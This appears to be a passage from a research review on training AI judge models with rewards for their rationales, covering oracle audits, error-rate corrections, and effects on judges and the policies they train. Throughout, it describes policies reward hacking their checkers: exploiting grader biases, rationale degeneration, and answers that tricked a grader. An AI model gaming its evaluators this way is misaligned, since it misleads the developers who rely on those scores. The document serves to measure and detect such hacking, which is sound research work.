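Failures found in this way can improve the reference as well as the oracle. Early in their work, Qin and colleagues found that the oracle accepted "No, it does not reduce mortality" as an honest answer about vitamin D, although the evidence was too weak to support either a yes or a no. The certificate had prohibited overclaiming in only one direction. They corrected the certificate and reran the oracle on the same answer to confirm that the answer now failed.

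*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a checker known biases, so that researchers can study how training comes to exploit them. A developer could test an audit the same way, by giving a copy of the oracle a deliberate preference for long rationales, briefly training a judge on it and checking whether the audit detects the problem.

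### Agreement late in training

An audit before training covers rationales that the judge wrote before it learned from the oracle. Training then favours rationales the oracle accepts, including those it accepts by mistake, so the audited sample becomes less and less representative of what the judge writes.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this for policies. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the checker had newly credited since the previous measurement. They then calculated the share, weighted by each criterion's importance, that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. They repeated this for two checkers and two subjects:

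| Checker and subject | Agreement with the three models before training | Rejected share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Agreement can be 92% even when 20% of new credits are wrong, because few criteria change between measurements. Suppose that, out of 1,000 criteria, a policy's answers come to meet 40 more and the checker wrongly credits another 10. Only 1% of all the criteria have a new mistake, but 10 of the 50 credits the policy has just learned to obtain, or 20%, are wrong.

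The three models also make mistakes, with averaged F1 scores of about 0.79 to 0.81 against human graders. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support their grades. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

GPT-OSS-120B is also R-Align's checker, so its steady error rate is encouraging. But Mahmoud and colleagues studied policies that answer questions, and a judge may find different weaknesses in the checker. Lai and colleagues didn't repeat their human study on rationales from the trained judges. Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked their meta reward model throughout training, but compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, not with people.

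These audits are expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no second oracle. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers and calculate how much less likely each answer would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. When GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during training, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the three models' scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end. When the model being trained is a judge, the reference rationale could replace the rubric, although nobody appears to have tried this.

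### When one model sets the test and marks it

Gemini 3 Pro writes R-Align's references, grades its benchmark and has the lowest spurious correctness of any model on it. If Gemini favours its own reasons, the benchmark could overrate R-Align's judges as well as Gemini. R-Align rewards its judges for matching references that Gemini wrote, then tests them against new references written the same way, with Gemini as the grader. The judges trained on an outcome reward were not trained to match Gemini's references, so some of R-Align's advantage on the benchmark could come from learning which reasons Gemini tends to give.

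The validation is not entirely circular. GPT-OSS-120B did the checking during training, so the judges didn't learn from Gemini's grading decisions. The HelpSteer3 part of the benchmark is the most trustworthy because its references also draw on human comments. Judges with higher fidelity scores also tended to train better policies, and some of the tests of those policies, such as mathematics competitions, have exact answers that can be graded without a language model. A stronger check would be to score the trained judges against MetaJudge's lists of human reasons, using a model from another family to do the matching.

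Researchers sometimes argue that a shared evaluator is harmless when comparing methods. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, a study of long-form writing, Xu, Hao and colleagues (November 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to train policies and to grade them. They compared an untrained model, a policy rewarded once per document and a policy rewarded once per paragraph. They write that any systematic bias "affects all conditions equally" because the same evaluator graded every method.

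This would be true if the bias added the same amount to every score. Write the score of method $m$ as its real quality $Q_m$ plus a bias $b_m$. The difference between two methods is then

$$S_1 - S_2 = (Q_1 - Q_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

The bias cancels only if $b_1 = b_2$. Training on the evaluator's scores tends to break this equality, because a policy that learns more effectively from the evaluator also learns more of the features the evaluator overrates. If Gemini 2.5 Flash overrates smooth transitions, for example, the untrained model gains little from this, but a policy rewarded for the coherence of each paragraph could gain a lot. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose much further than the stronger models' scores did, which shows this effect.

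The ranking that Xu, Hao and colleagues report may well still be right. A Qwen evaluator put the three methods in the same order, and so did human annotators, with mean ranks of 1.84 for paragraph rewards, 2.41 for document rewards and 2.72 for the untrained model. Strict rankings of three outputs must have means that add up to 6, but these add up to 6.97, so either the researchers counted ties in an unusual way or there is an error. Agreement on the order also doesn't validate the size of the improvement. On the larger Qwen model, the paragraph method led the document method by 2.81 points out of 100, and a bias that affects the two methods unequally could account for part of that lead.

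### Estimating error rates from a small human sample

People can check a few hundred rationales, while an oracle can score millions. Statistical methods can combine the two. Suppose a share $\theta$ of rationales is bad. The oracle rejects a share TPR of the bad ones (its true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the good ones (its false-positive rate). The overall share that it rejects is

$$q = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \theta) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

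and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If the oracle rejects 40% of rationales, and a human audit finds that it catches 90% of bad rationales (TPR) and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones (FPR), then about 37.5% of the rationales are actually bad. If the FPR were 20%, the estimate would fall to about 29%, so a small error in the audit matters. Prediction-powered inference avoids modeling the two error rates. It takes the oracle's average label over the large sample and adds the average of the human label minus the oracle label over the small, human-audited sample.

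Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate $\theta$, TPR and FPR together from both samples. They also restrict TPR and FPR to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, so that a few odd labels don't badly distort the estimate. This introduces some bias if the ranges are wrong, but in their experiments it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating the rates separately for examples grouped by the evaluating model's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The benefit was greatest when human labels were scarce.

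These methods assume that both samples come from the same model, but the judge changes during training. Suppose it learns to write bad rationales that the oracle accepts, so that the TPR falls from 90% to 50% while half of all rationales are now bad. The oracle will reject 30% of them. A developer who applies the old error rates will estimate that only 25% are bad, down from 37.5% at the start, and conclude that the judge has improved. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own human labels. Even then, the method corrects only the estimate of the overall rate and doesn't correct the reward that any individual rationale received.

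### A validation protocol

A developer could combine these checks as follows. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. **Blind human audit.** Before training, collect 400 rationales from several judges, half of which the oracle accepted. Three people first decide whether each rationale justifies the verdict, without seeing the reference or the oracle's decision. They then see the reference and decide whether the rationale matches it. The first answer tests the whole method, including the reference, and the second tests only the oracle's matching. At five minutes per rationale, this takes about 100 hours of work. Because the sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected rationales, the developer has to weight the results back to their real proportions before calculating error rates.

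2. **Held-out oracle family.** Choose a second oracle from a family that has no part in writing references, scoring rationales or selecting checkpoints. Have it write its own references for a few hundred pairs and score several rationales for each pair. Compare the two oracles' decisions within each pair. People should review the disagreements and also a sample of the agreements, in case both oracles make the same mistake.

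3. **Planted flaws.** Prepare about 100 examples of each flaw, along with sound rationales in varied wording. Run the set again whenever the oracle, its instructions or the references change, and add every new trick that turns up during training.

4. **Repeated audits.** Every few hundred steps, have people check 100 fresh rationales, taken mainly from pairs on which the oracle used to reject the judge's rationales and now accepts them. Pause training if the share that people reject keeps rising while the oracle's scores improve.

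5. **Error rates by subgroup.** Report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected rationales separately, and divide both by length, subject, difficulty and whether the reference came from human comments or only from a label. The length-biased oracle described earlier accepted 10% of short invalid rationales and 30% of long ones. With 50 invalid rationales of each length, the 95% confidence interval for that 20-point gap would run from about 5 to 35 points, so smaller groups could easily miss it.

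## Measured effects on judges and on the policies they train

An oracle that passes these checks is still worth its cost only if it leads to a better judge, and a better judge matters mainly because of the policy it trains. Three studies trained a judge twice on the same pairs, once with an outcome reward alone and once with a reward that also depended on the rationale:

| Method | Judge | Oracle during training | Pairs and references |
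|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team's method | Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Turbo | HelpSteer3, with human explanations |
| R-Align | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-120B | HelpSteer3 and three other collections, with references by Gemini 3 Pro |
| RM-NLHF | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-5-mini and a meta reward model | 164,062 pairs, 22% with human critiques |

The rationale reward raised average scores in all three studies, for the judges and for the policies they trained. It's less clear why.

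### Accuracy of the verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their judges on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The scores are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome and rationale | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
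| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome and rationale | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

Most of the improvement is on JudgeBench. The paper's text gives a gain of more than 7 points there for both judges, but its table shows 9.1 for the smaller judge and 6.3 for the larger. JudgeBench is also small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 350 pairs, so the gains amount to 32 and 22 more correct verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues highlight code, where the larger judge went from 32 to 40 correct verdicts out of 42, but the smaller one only from 36 to 38.

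The outcome reward rose almost identically with and without the rationale reward, so the two versions of each judge predicted HelpSteer3 labels about equally well, but their results differed on unfamiliar tests. The comparison doesn't include the untrained Qwen models, so it doesn't show whether outcome training helped or harmed the judges on those tests.

R-Align had less effect on verdicts. Lai and colleagues report that the 14B judge's label accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 75.5% with an outcome reward and 76.3% with R-Align. On PPE-Preference, it was 65.7% with both. The only clear gain was on RewardBench2, from 88.1% to 92.0%. The 8B judge's accuracy changed by less than a point on all three benchmarks. The strict gate did not visibly reduce accuracy for either judge.

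In RM-NLHF, the 7B judge averaged 63.4% over seven tests with the process reward and 61.6% without it, a gain of about 1.9 points. The paper reports a mistaken average that would put the gain at 3.2 points. The judge improved on every test, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on LitBench, whose labels come from readers' upvotes, to 3.2 points on RewardBench2.

Wang, Wang and colleagues give more prominence to a comparison with published judges built on the same base model, in which their 7B judge beat RRM by 4.5 points and RM-R1 by 5.9. But the version without the process reward beat RRM by 2.6 points, so more than half of the lead over RRM came from other differences, such as the training data. Their 32B judge averaged 73.0%, against 70.4% for RM-R1 and 74.6% for GPT-5, but they report no version of it without the process reward. An 8B Skywork scalar reward model scored 68.7%, well above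 their 7B generative judge.

R1-Reward, whose oracle checks only whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, lacks the comparison that would show what the oracle contributed. Zhang and colleagues removed other parts of their method one at a time and measured accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test with images:

| Version of R1-Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.9% |
| Without the filter for extreme advantages | 69.0% |
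| Without the limit on extreme probability ratios | 67.4% |
| Imitation of GPT-4o only, no reinforcement learning | 64.8% |

The table has no row for the consistency reward. Zhang and colleagues write that removing it led to "significant hallucination behaviors" and made evaluation unstable, but they don't report the accuracy without it, or how often the reasoning contradicted the verdict with or without it. The OS-Oracle study measured both accuracy and the frequency of such contradictions.

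### Rationale degeneration and recovery

The effects on rationales were larger. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured rationale consistency, the average share of the human reasons that a judge finds, on HelpSteer3 and on their 207 creative-writing pairs. DeepSeek-R1 did the matching:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
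| Outcome and rationale reward | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

The paper calls the decline in the second row "rationale degeneration". The HelpSteer3 pairs average 4.37 human reasons each, so the untrained judge found roughly 1.1 per pair, the outcome-trained judge 0.9, and the judge trained with the rationale reward 1.6.

On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the judge trained with the rationale reward scored only 0.0141 higher than the untrained judge. If a judge's score on a single pair typically changes by 0.2 between versions, chance alone would shift the average over 207 pairs by about 0.014. The rationale reward seems to have prevented degeneration on creative writing without teaching the judge many more of the reasons people give in that domain.

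Wang, Liu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason. Outcome-only training raised the share of reasons with one-sided praise from 17.76% to 61.97%, but with the rationale reward the share was only 0.05%. The share of reasons that cited specific evidence from the answers rose to 98.7%.

The drop from 62% to 0.05% is so large that it probably reflects the form of the references. GPT-5's lists of human reasons contained hardly any praise, so a judge could get little reward for praising an answer. The set of flaw labels also has no category for one-sided criticism, so a judge could list four faults in answer A, ignore answer B, and avoid the label. The drop therefore shows that the judge learned to look for faults, but not that it compares the answers fairly.

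RM-NLHF's judge also became more critical and used a wider vocabulary. Its critiques on the HelpSteer3 validation set contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-trained judge.

R-Align reduced spurious correctness for both judges and on all three sets of pairs:

| Test | 8B, outcome | 8B, R-Align | 14B, outcome | 14B, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
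| RewardBench2 | 25.9% | 21.7% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| PPE-Preference | 47.4% | 34.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

The 14B judge benefited more from R-Align than the 8B judge. On HelpSteer3, its fidelity score, which counts both verdict and rationale, rose from 40.1% to 54.0%. On all three sets, the 8B judge trained with R-Align had a higher fidelity score than the 14B judge trained on outcomes. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded the judges, which may inflate R-Align's scores. Even so, when the 14B judge trained with R-Align reached a correct verdict on HelpSteer3, its reasons were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

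Wang, Wang and colleagues ran two experiments that tested how useful rationales are, rather than how closely they resemble a reference. Both used HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems with automated tests that decide whether a program works. In the first, a 7B model wrote eight programs for each problem and a judge picked one. Programs chosen at random would have worked 77.1% of the time. The outcome-trained judge did slightly worse than random choice, picking working programs 75.0% of the time, while the judge trained with the process reward did so 86.0% of the time.

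The second experiment isolates the effect of the critiques. The RM-NLHF judge picked the two best programs, then it and the outcome-trained judge each wrote critiques of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new program guided only by each judge's critiques. The new programs worked 87.2% of the time with the RM-NLHF judge's critiques and 82.3% with the outcome-trained judge's, a difference of eight problems that could partly be luck. The difference was smaller on mathematics problems (68.4% against 67.0%). Still, this is some of the best evidence that the rationale reward improves what a judge writes, because the programs were scored on whether they worked, not against a reference or by a language model's opinion.

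### Effects on policies

For their policy experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues took a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, gave it brief training in following instructions, and then trained it for 90 steps with each version of the 30B judge. The scores are percentages on Arena-Hard-V2, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the two trained policies:

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
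|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.61 | 41.12 |
| Trained with the outcome-only judge | 19.10 (17.5–20.9) | 62.00 (60.3–63.6) |
| Trained with the rationale-rewarded judge | 21.22 (19.6–23.4) | 69.08 (67.5–71.0) |

The intervals overlap on hard prompts but are well apart on creative writing. They reflect only uncertainty in the evaluation, so they don't show how much the result would vary across repeated training runs.

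Creative writing improved most in the comparison with the outcome-only judge, whose rationales had become much worse in that domain. The rationale consistency of the judge with supervised reasoning was only slightly higher than the untrained model's on creative writing, but it was 0.085 higher than the outcome-only judge's, a gap six times as large.

Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative prompts contain requirements, such as a word limit or an element the story must include, that an outcome-trained judge doesn't check carefully. They could test this by scoring prompts with and without such requirements separately. People would also need to read some of the answers, because a language model grades Arena-Hard-V2. In the March 2026 study of reasoning judges, policies scored about 90% in creative writing with answers that tricked the grader.

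R-Align's policies faced a wider range of tests. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with six different judges and evaluated each policy on eight benchmarks. Five of these have exact scoring: two years of a mathematics competition (AIME), GPQA for science, LiveCodeBench for programming and IFBench for instruction following. On the other three (WildBench, Arena-Hard-V2 and MultiChallenge), a language model grades the answers. Averaging the two groups separately gives a more mixed picture than the overall score:

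| Judge that trained the policy | Exact scoring | Graded by a model | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome reward | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome reward | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

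R-Align did better than the outcome reward in both groups of tests and for both judges, but no policy beat the starting model on the exactly scored tests. All of the improvement over the starting model therefore came from tests that a language model grades. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, which researchers call the "alignment tax" and which R-Align reduced but did not remove.

R-Align lowered some individual scores. With the 8B judge, the policy's IFBench score fell from 30.3 to 26.9, further below the starting model's 32.0, and its MultiChallenge score fell from 55.0 to 51.7. With the 14B judge, IFBench stayed at 31.6 and MultiChallenge rose from 51.7 to 55.7, though the untrained 14B judge had produced the highest MultiChallenge score, 58.6. Changes this large in both directions suggest considerable noise, and the paper gives only one result for each judge. The overall gains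 of 2.1 and 2.3 points are more credible because they agree with each other, but two pairs of runs are too few for a precise estimate.

The text of the paper also misreports the policy's LiveCodeBench score as recovering to 75.4, which is its score on the 2024 mathematics competition. The LiveCodeBench score was 51.5, still higher than the 47.4 with the outcome-trained judge.

In the RM-NLHF experiment, two 7B policies trained for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts, one with each version of the 7B judge. Four language models then compared their answers on Arena-Hard-V2:

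| Grader | RM-NLHF policy wins | Outcome-only policy wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 5.5 |

All four graders preferred the RM-NLHF policy, by an average of 12.9 points. The largest margin was four times the smallest, so the average depends heavily on the choice of graders. The preferred policy wrote shorter answers, so a simple preference for longer answers cannot explain the result.

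The Qwen and RM-NLHF runs lasted only 90 and 100 steps. Policies often take longer than that to find a judge's weaknesses, so these results don't establish that a rationale-trained judge would remain reliable in a long run.

### How much the fidelity correlation depends on one judge

Lai and colleagues report that a judge's fidelity predicts how good a policy it will train, which would let developers choose between judges without running expensive experiments. Across their judges, the correlation between a judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and its policy's average score was 0.947, compared with only 0.366 for label accuracy.

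The analysis appears to cover seven judges, the six in the policy table and RRM-32B, the outcome-trained judge whose policy collapsed. Lai and colleagues don't list an average score for that policy, but a value of about 54.8 reproduces five of their six published correlations to within rounding. Recalculating the correlations from the six listed judges shows how much RRM-32B matters:

| Test set | Label accuracy, published | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, published | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
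|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench2 | 0.382 | 0.66 | 0.924 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.65 | 0.963 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three test sets, but label accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. RRM-32B belongs in the analysis because fidelity is meant to detect judges with good accuracy and bad reasons, but it is only one case.

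Seven judges are too few to distinguish the two correlations reliably. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.68 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.947 and about −0.53 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.366, so the intervals overlap. The effective sample is even smaller than seven because six of the judges are three versions each of two Qwen models.

Fidelity also doesn't explain some of the differences between these judges. The outcome-trained 8B and 14B judges had almost the same fidelity on HelpSteer3, 40.4% and 40.1%, but their policies averaged 57.6 and 59.4. Outcome training lowered the 14B judge's fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, but its policy did very slightly better than the policy trained with the original 14B judge. A convincing test would need perhaps 20 judges from several model families, chosen so that fidelity and accuracy don't rise together, with more than one policy run for each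 judge.

### Oracle, references or human information

A judge trained with human explanations receives more information about each pair than one trained with labels. In the advertisement case, the label records only that B won, while the explanation gives four separate points. The improvement in the Qwen study could therefore come from the extra human information rather than from the way the judge received it. Wang, Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with a judge that first learned to imitate the human explanations and then trained on an outcome reward. That judge would have had the same information without an oracle.

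The oracle's strength explains little in that study, since Qwen3-Turbo was no stronger than the larger judge. RM-NLHF's oracle, GPT-5-mini, may be stronger than the 7B judge, but it was a poor checker without a human reference. Both studies are good evidence for rewarding agreement with human reasons, but weak evidence that a stronger model's judgment improves a smaller judge.

R-Align comes closer to testing that idea, because on the pairs without human comments, anything the judge learned beyond the label came from Gemini 3 Pro. But Lai and colleagues report no run without HelpSteer3, so their results don't separate Gemini's contribution from the annotators'.

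A third possibility is that the rationale reward lets the judge learn from more of its data in the same number of steps, regardless of who wrote the references. With a rationale reward, GRPO can learn from groups in which every verdict is correct, which it can't do with an outcome reward. If the judge is right about a pair 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are like that. A developer could control for this by giving the outcome-only judge extra pairs until both versions had trained on the same number of groups with unequal rewards.

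The judge may also learn a general habit of looking for concrete faults rather than the particular reasons for each pair. An RM-NLHF experiment suggests this, because a judge trained with human critiques for only half of HelpSteer3 was about as good as one trained with human critiques for every pair. On the other half, the meta reward model had no human reasons to compare with, so it could reward critiques only according to what it had learned about good critiques in general. Wang, Wang and colleagues caution that this result may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of data. A habit of checking for faults would also explain why the Qwen team's judges improved on JudgeBench's knowledge and reasoning questions but hardly got better at finding the human reasons in creative writing.

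One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would train the same judge on the same HelpSteer3 pairs in five ways, several times each:

- with an outcome reward only
- by imitating the human explanations first, then with an outcome reward
- with human references and a small checker
- with references that Gemini writes from the label alone, and the same small checker
- with a large proprietary model that scores each rationale without any reference

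Comparing the second and third runs would show whether human explanations help more when an oracle uses them than when they are used for imitation. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether Gemini's reasons can replace human ones. The fifth run is the simplest form of oracle supervision, which none of these three studies used to train a judge.
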